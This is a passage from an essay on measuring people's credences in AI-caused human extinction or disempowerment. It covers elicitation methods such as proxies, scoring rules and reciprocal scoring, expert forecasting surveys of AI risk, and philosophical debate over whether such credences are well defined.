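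This method can reveal more about her beliefs about extinction than any bet, but it needs several assumptions. She must accept the astronomers' figure. She must also expect equally good futures after either rescue, which she won't if she thinks a world saved from AI-caused extinction would probably end up under AI rule. Since nobody can offer her either rescue, her choice is as hypothetical as those Karni and Schmeidler asked for.

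Drèze's own method would need a donor to have real influence, and prizes large enough to change which outcome she tries to bring about. The archer switched sides for $50. No sum would make most donors want humanity to die out, so an observer would never see them switch. Even if an observer could see a switch, a gift that lowers a risk of 0.1 by one part in a million leaves it at 0.0999999, and the donor's willingness to bet would change far too little to measure. The head of an AI company may have much more influence, but slowing down would cost the company money, and Baccelli's result assumes that exerting influence costs nothing.

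In several models Karni published between 2011 and 2014, a person chooses both an action that affects the outcome and a bet that depends on a signal she receives. The signal gives the observer more choices to compare, but the person must still be able to influence the outcome.

### Watching how people respond to information

In 2019 the economist Jay Lu found that an observer can infer a person's credences from her reactions to many pieces of news, if the observer also knows how often each kind of news arrives. Her reaction to a single piece of news is not enough, as the exchange-rate example showed.

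A loan officer shows how this can work. Before each decision she receives a credit report that is either good or bad. Suppose a good report comes in for 90 percent of the applicants who would repay and for 30 percent of those who would default. She approves a loan exactly when the report is good, and the bank's records show that she approves 75 percent of applications. If p is her credence, before seeing a report, that an applicant will repay, then

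0.75 = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p),

so p is 0.75. How much she would mind a default does not enter into the calculation. It helps to determine which reports lead her to approve a loan, but not how often good reports arrive.

This version assumes that she knows how reliable the reports are and expects good reports as often as they actually occur. Lu also has a version for an observer who doesn't know how reliable the signals are but can compare choices made with two signals, one more informative than the other.

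Tsakas calls the approach very promising but notes that it may need a lot of data. Banks, employers and doctors make the same kind of decision repeatedly, whereas humanity will lose control to AI systems once or not at all. An AI company could use Lu's method on a reviewer who decides thousands of times whether to let an AI agent carry out an action that a monitoring system has flagged. The result would be her credence that a typical flagged action is harmful, which is very different from her credence in permanent disempowerment.

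### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas has a method that works for events that happen only once. The observer offers someone bets on a proxy, Tsakas's term for something related to the event she cares about, rather than on the event itself.

His example is the woman whose paralysed husband may recover. The observer tells her that her husband is in a trial where he has a 50 percent chance of getting a promising drug and otherwise gets a placebo. She does not find out which he got, and he does not know about the trial, so there is no placebo effect. The observer asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. The observer then pays her for the accuracy of whichever answer turns out to apply.

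A ticket works in the same way. Suppose it pays $1 if the husband got the drug, but the purchase is cancelled and refunded unless he recovers. If c is the price and m is the value of a dollar to her when he is well, then when he recovers she gains (1 − c) × m if he got the drug and loses c × m if he did not. Since m multiplies both the gain and the loss, it doesn't affect the highest price she will pay, which equals her credence that he got the drug, given that he recovers. A similar ticket, refunded unless he stays paralysed, gives her credence that he got the drug, given that he stays paralysed.

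In the example, her answers are 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. Let p be her credence that he will recover while the trial is running. The overall chance that he got the drug is 0.5, so

0.5 = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p),

and p is 0.25. Multiplying each answer by the credence in the corresponding outcome fills in the table.

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
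| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The 0.25 includes the chance that the drug helps him. Without the trial, her credence would have been the same as her current credence given that he is on the placebo, which is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

The usual method inferred from her insurance choice that her credence in his recovery was 0.90. If her credence is really 0.10, the same choice implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he does not. The figures are invented and 81 is an extreme ratio, but they show how wrong the usual method can be, and how measuring a credence can reveal values that bets alone cannot determine.

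The method has four conditions.

| Condition | In the drug trial |
|---|---|
| Once the outcome is known, she has no stake in the proxy | If he has recovered, she does not care whether he had the drug |
| Some result of the proxy leaves her original credence unchanged | A placebo does not affect his chances |
| She accepts a known probability for the proxy | A 50 percent chance of getting the drug |
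| The proxy is related to the outcome in the right way | She thinks the drug affects recovery |

The observer can't confirm the first three conditions from her choices, so he has to judge whether they are plausible, much as economists do with instrumental variables, the outside factors they use to separate cause from correlation. If the first condition holds, he can check the last one from her answers.

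Tsakas proves that, when the first three conditions hold, the observer can find her credences if and only if her answers for the different outcomes are linearly independent. With several outcomes, the equation for p becomes a set of equations, one for each result of the proxy:

known chance of a result = the sum, over all outcomes, of (credence in the outcome) × (her credence in that result, given the outcome).

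Linear independence guarantees exactly one solution. If she gave identical answers for two outcomes, the observer could move probability from one to the other and every equation would still hold. A proxy must also have at least as many possible results as there are outcomes, so distinguishing four AI futures requires at least four results.

The theorem is sound, but small mistakes can change the answer considerably. If the wife said 0.45 instead of 0.4 for the case where her husband stays paralysed, her calculated credence in his recovery without the trial would be 0.06 instead of 0.10. If she said 0.35, it would be 0.13. The error grows as the link between proxy and outcome weakens. She also has to reason correctly about hypothetical cases, which many people find difficult. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) suggests using other data to correct for people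 who don't revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability.

### A proxy for losing control

A proxy for rule by AI can't resemble the drug trial, because nobody will toss a coin to decide whether the world adopts a safety measure. Even if a government did, people might well still care how the coin landed once they knew whether AI ruled. A researcher might have lost her job because of a strict measure, whether or not it prevented a takeover, and a dollar would then be worth more to her with the measure than without it.

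Tsakas also describes proxies based on evidence that may be worthless. In one example, a doctor has predicted that the husband will recover, but there is a 50 percent chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing. An observer can create such a proxy by collecting forecasts from experts, or even AI tools, and mixing them with random ones.

Suppose a researcher thinks the future will bring either comfortable disempowerment or human control, and an observer wants to know her credence in comfortable disempowerment. He fills an urn with balls. Some carry an expert's forecast, either "humans lose control" or "humans keep control", and the others carry one of these phrases, chosen at random. He draws a ball that reads "humans lose control" and tells her, truthfully, that half the balls with these words are real forecasts. He then asks how likely it is that this ball is a real forecast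 if humans do lose control, and how likely if they don't.

She answers 0.7 and 0.45. Her credence p in disempowerment after seeing the ball therefore satisfies 0.5 = 0.7p + 0.45(1 − p), so p = 0.2. A random ball is no evidence about the future, so her original credence equals her credence given that the ball is random, which is 0.2 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.12.

The no-stakes condition now requires that, once it is settled whether humans have lost control, she does not care whether the ball was real. This is much easier to believe than that a dollar will be worth the same to her under AI rule as under human control. The condition could fail if, for example, she had written one of the forecasts herself and her reputation depended on it. The observer also needs some way to pay her in a world run by AI systems, and she has to trust that he will. If she does, it makes no difference whether a dollar there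 is worth half as much or ten times as much as it is now.

Tsakas recommends a similar design for voters, whose forecasts tend to favour the candidate they support. Part of the bias may be wishful thinking, and part may arise because money would be worth more or less to them if their side lost. The same design could help show whether people who welcome AI successors and people who dread them really disagree about the chances.

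For extinction, the method fails at the first step. Suppose the researcher now considers only extinction and survival, and the ball reads "humans die out". The observer can reward her for an accurate answer about the ball if humanity survives, and she again says 0.45. He can't reward her for an accurate answer if humanity dies out, because no prize would matter to her then. She might as well give any number. Call her true credence for that case a. The observer knows only that

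0.5 = a × p + 0.45(1 − p),

which has a solution for every a from 0.5 to 1. If a is 0.6, her original credence in extinction is 27 percent. If a is 0.7, it is 12 percent, and if a is 0.9, it is 2 percent. Over the whole range it can be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Paying her in advance does not help, because the reward has to depend on whether humanity dies out, and nobody knows that yet. Tsakas assumes in the main argument that there are no null states. For other cases, Tsakas proposes in a footnote that the observer first use the person's choices to find which states she gives positive probability. That works if she is indifferent only in states she considers impossible. If she is indifferent only because she would be dead, the observer would wrongly conclude that she gives extinction zero probability.

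The method could work for a person who cares about something that would outlast humanity. If she wanted an archive of human culture to survive, the observer could promise to have machines add more works to it the more accurate her answer was. He would need to know that she cared about the archive, but not how much, and that she did not mind whether the ball was real.

### People who do not maximise expected utility

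So far we have assumed that each person has a single credence in each state, but many people who worry about AI would rather give a range. The maxmin rule described earlier ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over that range. It suits such people if they are cautious, and their choices under it can reveal more about them than choices under expected utility can.

Suppose a cautious bettor takes seriously every credence in comfortable disempowerment from 0.1 to 0.4. With no tickets, she considers herself 100 units worse off in D than in K. An extra dollar is worth 1 unit to her in K and half a unit in D. As long as she would be worse off in D, her expected utility is lowest at a credence of 0.4, so she will pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in D. If she already stands to receive $200 in D, the two states are equally good for her. With more than that, D is the better state,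 her expected utility is lowest at a credence of 0.1, and she will pay only about 5 cents.

An observer can see the price drop when she reaches $200. If he gives her an extra $1 in K, the price drops at $202 instead. An extra dollar in K therefore does as much for her as an extra $2 in D, so a dollar in D must be worth half as much to her as a dollar in K. He can use this ratio to convert the prices of 25 cents and 5 cents into credences of 0.4 and 0.1.

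Mononen illustrates the idea with an extremely cautious buyer of health insurance, who takes seriously every probability of injury from 0 to 1. She buys exactly enough cover to be as well off injured as healthy, so her choice reveals which payments are equally good for her in the two states. Mononen calls the failure to identify beliefs under expected utility a "knife-edge case". Rescaling has to turn every probability in a person's range into another proper probability, which is impossible if the range is wide enough in every direction. Rescaling failed for the archer for the same reason.

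Baccelli had already noticed that the probability depends on the act both for someone who uses the maxmin rule and for the archer. The maxmin user evaluates each act with whichever probability makes it look worst, and the archer evaluates each pair of prizes with whichever probability she would bring about. Baccelli therefore rejects the view that only people who can influence an event reveal their beliefs about it. But an optimist with no influence who always used the most favourable probability in her range would make the same choices as the archer, so choices alone don't show whether a person has influence or is just optimistic.

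How much this helps with AI depends on the person. The observer learned the value of a dollar in D from the point at which $200 made up for living under AI rule. Someone who thinks that no sum could make up for it never reaches that point. All her bets fit a single credence of 0.4, just as if she maximised expected utility, so the observer again can't separate her credence from how she values money in D. The range also has to cover the chance of disempowerment itself. If she is sure that this chance is exactly 10 percent and unsure only about what would happen afterwards, her choices won't reveal how she values money in D compared with K.

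Extinction is a problem here too, because Mononen can't identify utilities in a state where no consequence affects the person's choices. The model assigns such a state zero probability by definition.

The original problem remains in full in some models outside expected utility. In one family of these models, the weight a person gives a state depends on whether an act's result in that state is one of its better or worse ones. Mononen reports that Chew and Wang showed in 2020 that an observer can identify beliefs in a two-state example of such a model, but that Karni showed the same year that the observer can't if the probabilities may depend on how the results rank. Baccelli explains that such results are delicate because, if both the probabilities and the utilities can change from one act to another, an observer can apply the rescaling argument to each act separately.

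Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, proposes a model that separates imprecise beliefs from tastes that may depend on the state. Mononen points out that Hill assumes the best and worst acts have the same utility in every state. For AI futures, that would mean some prize makes life under AI rule exactly as good as the best available life under human control, which many people deny.

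Even a unique answer may not measure belief. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 could reflect how uncertain the bettor is, or she could have a narrower range in mind and widen it out of caution when money is at stake. Baccelli considers this a serious drawback, since the aim was to separate beliefs from other attitudes. Many philosophers also think that a rational person maximises expected utility, and these methods achieve nothing for such a person.

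The statistician Robert Nau drew a more radical conclusion from the same problem. He says, in a passage that Baccelli quotes, that true probability makes sense only if we treat it as basic and let people reveal it through "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

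## Stated probabilities and rewards for accuracy

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are verbal reports like those Nau had in mind. Someone asks a researcher or forecaster for a number and writes down the answer. Baccelli calls this the direct approach. It would have worked for the election expert, who could have said that the candidate she dreads will win. Because people may answer carelessly or dishonestly, economists and forecasting tournaments often reward them for accuracy. But the value of a reward, like that of a winning ticket, can depend on the outcome.

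### How a scoring rule can distort a report

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's reward according to the probability she states and what then happens. The obvious formula, which pays her in proportion to the probability she gave the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Suppose she believes comfortable disempowerment (D) has a 1/3 chance and human control (K) a 2/3 chance, and she earns $1 for every percentage point she assigned to the outcome that occurs. An honest report earns her $33 in D and $67 in K, or $56 on average. Reporting 0% for D and 100% for K earns her nothing in D and $100 in K, or $67 on average.

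Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report has the highest expected reward. The best-known example is the quadratic score, which penalises the square of the error. Forecasting tournaments use a version of it called the Brier score. If the forecaster reports a probability q for D, she receives

$100 × [1 − (1 − q)²] in D, and $100 × [1 − q²] in K.

Raising q slightly increases her reward in D at a rate proportional to 1 − q and reduces it in K at a rate proportional to q. If her credence in D is p, and a dollar is worth m_D to her in D and m_K in K, the gain and the loss balance when

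p × m_D × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × m_K × q.

Her best report is therefore

q = p × m_D / [p × m_D + (1 − p) × m_K].

If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, this reduces to q = p, and she should report her true credence. The table covers cases where a dollar's value differs between the states and her credence is 1/3. The last three columns give the expected value of each report, counting a dollar in K as 1.

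| Report for D | Paid in D | Paid in K | Dollar worth the same in D | Dollar worth half in D | Dollar worthless in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 | 66.7 | 66.7 | **66.7** |
| 0.20 | $36 | $96 | 76.0 | **70.0** | 64.0 |
| 0.33 | $56 | $89 | **77.8** | 68.5 | 59.3 |
| 0.50 | $75 | $75 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 50.0 |

If a dollar is worth half as much in D, she does best by reporting 0.20, which is also what an observer would infer from the 20 cents she would pay for a ticket on D. Other proper scoring rules lead to the same report, because she has the same incentives as someone with a credence of 0.20 who values money equally in both states. Tsakas observes that almost all published methods for eliciting beliefs recover this number, which equals the credence only if utility is state-independent. An organiser could double the rewards in D to offset the lower value of money there, but only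 if he knew that a dollar was worth half as much.

If rewards are worthless to her in D, as they would be after extinction, her best report is 0 whatever she believes. But she gains little by reporting 0 when her probability for D is already small. Someone who honestly reports a 5 percent chance of extinction gives up 25 cents of a possible $100 if humanity survives, and even a mild preference for honesty could outweigh that. For the same reason, the rule gives her little incentive to be careful. If her credence is 0.1 percent and she reports 1 percent, her expected loss is less than a cent, even if money is worth the same to her in both states.

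### Paying in lottery tickets

Researchers have a remedy for a different distortion, caused by dislike of risk. A report of 0.5 earns $75 whatever happens, so a cautious forecaster will move her report towards 0.5. If her utility is the square root of the reward in both states and her credence is 1/3, her best report is about 0.37.

The remedy is to reward her with chances of winning a fixed prize. Instead of $36 she gets a 36 percent chance of winning $100, and instead of $96 she gets a 96 percent chance. She either wins the $100 or gets nothing, so her expected utility rises in proportion to her chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk. If the prize is worth the same to her in both states, her best report is 1/3 again.

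These tickets, like the lottery for the engineer with AI shares, don't help if the value of the prize depends on the state. If winning $100 would do the forecaster half as much good in D as otherwise, her best report is still 0.20. If she would be dead in D, her best report is 0.

### Questions that nobody can score in time

Someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 might have to wait decades to be rewarded for accuracy, and no one would be left to pay her if extinction occurred. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) therefore recommends also scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which an organiser divides forecasters with good records into independent groups and rewards each person for coming close to another group's median forecast.

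This avoids the problem with the value of money. The organiser can pay at once, and the winner does not depend on whether humans later lose control, so the best report is the same whatever a dollar would be worth if they did.

But the method rewards agreement, and people can agree on a bad answer. If three forecasters all guess that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, that answer is stable because none of them can gain by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only careful answers are stable if everyone knows that at least one participant will research the question honestly and everyone expects honest research to lead to the same answer. They also discuss how forecasters might depart from their true beliefs by expecting others to be biased, ignoring information that others lack, being lazy or colluding. Information is less likely to stay private in a large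 team. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5 percent.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned people to groups. One group could win $100 prizes for the best Brier scores, another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by chance. The table gives the median error in each group, scaled so that lower numbers are better.

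| Reward | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best Brier scores | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| By chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring was about as good as the Brier score on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. Both scoring methods were better than no reward for accuracy. But participants had little reason to think that the superforecasters would be badly wrong about oil prices three weeks ahead.

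The method works less well when people know they disagree. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to report. Suppose she thinks extinction has a 20 percent chance, expects the other group's median to be 2 percent, and puts three times as much weight on the prize as on the truth. Her best report is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5 percent. Karger and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so that she expects the others to agree with her on average.

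This assumption is doubtful for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. After disagreeing for that long, participants had little reason to expect everyone to reach the same answer.

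### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it read background material, argued on an online forum and held moderated video calls in pairs. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The institute paid participants by the hour, so their best answers did not depend on what money would be worth after a catastrophe.

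*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, also defined the event without reference to whether it would be bad. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which humans lost power but lived comfortably did not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think that some AI takeovers would not meet this definition.

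| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
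| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Little of the slight convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

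Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and would raise their forecast of catastrophe from about 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it 25 percent and would lower their forecast from 25 to about 23 percent if it did not happen. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

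The two sides disagreed mostly about the more distant future. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that led to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They also reasoned differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

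The final medians differ by a factor of more than 150. Nobody's pay depended on the outcome, and the definition of "catastrophe" left little room for moral judgement, so neither the value of money nor the meaning of the word can explain much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common such differences are among experts.

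### Panels and surveys in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since June 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the wave from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

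| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Separate figures for each scenario let readers weight the scenarios by their own views about progress. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and ignores anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at about 6 percent. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this smaller kind of disaster, at 70 percent, while the public gave 35 percent.

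People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on the subject estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Most of them had chosen this work because they thought the risk was high. The question also covered outcomes in which nobody dies, and some respondents said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it.

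An earlier result from the expert panel shows how hard it can be to write a question that both rewards accuracy and reveals what someone believes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The institute can score answers to that question, but they also depend on how reliable the experts expect the panel to be. Suppose an expert's credence in rapid progress is 20 percent, and she thinks 90 percent of the panel would report it if it happened and 15 percent would report it even if it didn't. Her best answer under a quadratic score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 15 = 30 percent. The institute corrected the wording of its report after readers pointed out the mistake.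 At least one panellist had also misread the question, so it is hard to know what the 23 percent measures.

### Reports without a prize

For extinction, an unpaid answer has a clear advantage over a bet or a scoring rule, because a person who has no use for money after her death can still say, at no loss, that she thinks everyone will die. But she also gains nothing by thinking hard about her answer. In Karger and colleagues' experiment, people who were not rewarded for accuracy made larger errors than people who were, although the questions were much easier to research than extinction.

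A forecaster's record on other questions could show whether to trust her unpaid answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have now resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

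The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. So far, accuracy on those questions doesn't show whose long-run forecasts to believe, so it isn't a reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of AI risk.

People can score forecasts of human extinction only if humanity survives. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave AI catastrophe a probability of 0.0000001 percent, and this forecast will score better than one of 20 percent if humanity survives to 2100.

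Unpaid forecasters may also have other incentives. Suppose a researcher cares only about being remembered as an accurate forecaster. Her reputation would be worthless after human extinction because nobody would be left to remember her, so her best report would be a probability of 0 for extinction. Other incentives depend on what people think of a forecaster today. Someone who raises money for AI safety may benefit from giving a high number, and someone who works for an AI company may benefit from giving a low one.

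Anonymous surveys should reduce these pressures, but there is little evidence of how strong the pressures are. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* considered the theory that people give lower estimates in public than anonymously, but noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced notably lower numbers than that survey. The surveys asked different people somewhat different questions, so this is weak evidence against the theory. Peers also matter. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each side was whether people that side respected would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mainly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but could not rule out social pressure.

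Dread might also affect the probabilities people give, and psychologists have found biases in both directions. In 2007 Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed experiments on whether people consider an outcome more likely because they want it. The effect was clear when people guessed whether they would draw a lucky card, but there was little consistent evidence of it when they estimated probabilities. In 2009 Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn found that people judged a controllable event more likely if its consequences were extremely bad than if they were more neutral, even when the objective chance was the same. In 2010 Joachim Vosgerau published experiments suggesting that having a stake in an outcome can raise people's estimates of its probability, whether or not they want it to happen.

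Harris, Corner and Hahn's explanation is that underestimating a danger is often worse than overestimating it. A person's values can then affect her report even if she has no interest in money or reputation. Suppose a forecaster considers every probability of extinction from 0 to 20 percent equally well supported. If she thinks an underestimate is four times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, her best report is 16 percent. Someone who thought both errors equally bad would report 10 percent on the same evidence.

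None of these studies was about human extinction, so they can't be used to correct a published estimate. The tournament's results don't settle the direction of the bias either. Its forecasters were too hopeful about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Their optimism could have been wishful thinking or an ordinary mistake about costs.

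Dread alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants either. Many sceptics found even their own forecasts worryingly high, and one argued that policy should be the same whether AI had a 1 percent or a 25 percent chance of killing 60 percent of humanity. Dread would have to affect the two groups' estimates very differently to produce such different numbers.

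## Whether a credence in such an outcome is well defined

Lena says there is a 20 percent chance of comfortable disempowerment (D), and she thinks the only alternative is that humans keep control (K). Nobody pays her for the answer. A dollar would be worth half as much to her in D as in K, so by the ticket formula she would pay at most 11 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in D. The natural explanation is that her answer reports what she believes, while her bets also reflect how much she values money in each outcome. A sceptic would reply that she has no separate belief to report.

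### The sceptical argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A person's credence in an event is whatever her preferences determine it to be.
2. Her preferences between the acts available to her do not determine a probability if her utility may depend on the state, as the rescaling proof showed.
3. For human extinction or disempowerment, we have no special reason to assume that a prize is worth the same in every state.

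The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about Lena's credence in D, only about the product of probability and utility. A dollar delivered in D counts an eighth as much to her as a dollar delivered in K. An observer can describe this as a credence of 0.11 in D with a dollar worth the same in D and K, 0.20 with a dollar worth half as much in D, or 0.56 with a dollar worth a tenth as much in D. The sceptic takes all three to describe the same state of mind, just as "12 inches" and "one foot" describe the same length.

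The sceptic claims that people have no well-defined credence in such an outcome. This is stronger than the claim that their choices don't reveal one, since a person could have a well-defined credence that no choice reveals.

### Credences as summaries of preferences

People who accept the first premise are constructivists, in the terminology of Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. They see a probability as a way of describing the pattern in someone's preferences. Realists think that credences are part of a person's psychology, exist independently of preferences, and help to cause them. On a constructivist reading of Savage, thinking one event more likely than another is the same thing as preferring to bet on it, and the theorem turns these preferences into numbers. The philosopher Patrick Maher wrote in 1993 that attributing probabilities and utilities is "essentially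 a device for interpreting a person's preferences".

A constructivist could still give Lena a credence by defining it as the probability that fits her choices when a dollar has constant utility, which makes it 0.11. Tsakas describes an early view among theorists that constant utility is a convenient normalisation, and that it doesn't matter whether the resulting probability is the person's actual belief, because it predicts her choices between acts equally well. But using shares of world output instead of dollars would give a different number for Lena. A constructivist would then have to say either that she has one credence per prize or that one prize is the right one to use, and by the third premise we have no reason to favour any prize.

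Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject the first premise. A representation theorem proves that we can describe a person with orderly preferences as maximising expected utility, but not that the description is true. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities as before the blow, which no longer match his beliefs.

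A constructivist could reply that nobody could be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply needs a further assumption linking preferences to beliefs, which must be either an empirical claim or a definition. If it is an empirical claim, it conflicts with how people behave. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer, and experiments have found that people regularly violate the axioms. If it is a definition, it introduces a new technical term, written "degree of belief*". Since most people violate the axioms, most people have no degrees of belief*, so the term can't replace the ordinary notion we use to explain what people do.

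The example of Mr Smith, the downhearted husband, supports the same point and doesn't involve a blow to the head. He maximises expected utility and satisfies every axiom, yet the theorem still gives the wrong probability. Meacham and Weisberg list people with state-dependent utilities among those the theorem would misdescribe. A constructivist would object that the example assumes that Smith has a credence of one half, which is the point in dispute. That is true of any such example, so examples can't refute constructivism by themselves, but they do show how much of our ordinary talk about belief a constructivist has to give up.

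The evidence about groceries and computers is also a problem for the sceptic's conclusion. If people don't maximise expected utility, their choices may not determine the product of probability and utility either. If Lena cares more about $10 off her groceries than $10 off a computer, the ratio of one eighth could depend on how the observer presents the ticket. A sceptic who accepts only quantities that consistent preferences determine might have to reject the product as well as the credence.

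The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a different doubt in 2000. Suppose an observer replaces every probability p with 9p + 1, so that the scale runs from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. Lena's 0.2 for D becomes 2.8 and her 0.8 for K becomes 8.2. These numbers break the rules of probability, but the observer predicts the same preferences if he also changes the formula for valuing acts. Zynda suggested that the only real features of a person's degrees of belief are those that all such descriptions share, namely an ordering of events from less to more likely. If the observer may also vary Lena's utilities from state to state, her bets don't determine even that ordering. They fit a credence of 0.20 in D, which would mean she thinks human control more likely, but also a credence of 0.56, which would mean she thinks disempowerment more likely.

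### Nau's case for leaving them joined

De Finetti wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that it exists only in people's minds. Nau defends his practice of measuring it in money, even though the result mixes belief with the value of money, on the grounds that a person can make good decisions without separating the two. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, divides the small gambles a person will accept into two groups. "Belief gambles" reveal her probabilities, distorted by the marginal value of money, and "preference gambles" reveal her utilities, distorted by the same factor in the opposite direction. The distortions cancel when she combines the two kinds of gamble.

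Suppose Lena is thinking of moving to a remote farm. If D happens, living there would be as good for her as an extra $20,000 in D. If K happens, it would be as bad as losing $2,000 in K. An observer can learn both sums by asking what she would give up, in each state, to have the farm or to be rid of it. Her bets imply probabilities of 1/9 for D and 8/9 for K. The farm is therefore worth

1/9 × $20,000 − 8/9 × $2,000 = $444,

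and she should move. Now take her stated credence of 0.2 and count a dollar in K as 1 unit of utility and a dollar in D as half a unit. The farm is worth 0.2 × 10,000 − 0.8 × 2,000 = 400 units, so she should still move. If her credence were 5/9, or about 0.56, and a dollar in D were worth a tenth of a unit, the total would be about 222 units, and the decision would be the same. She never needs to know which description is correct.

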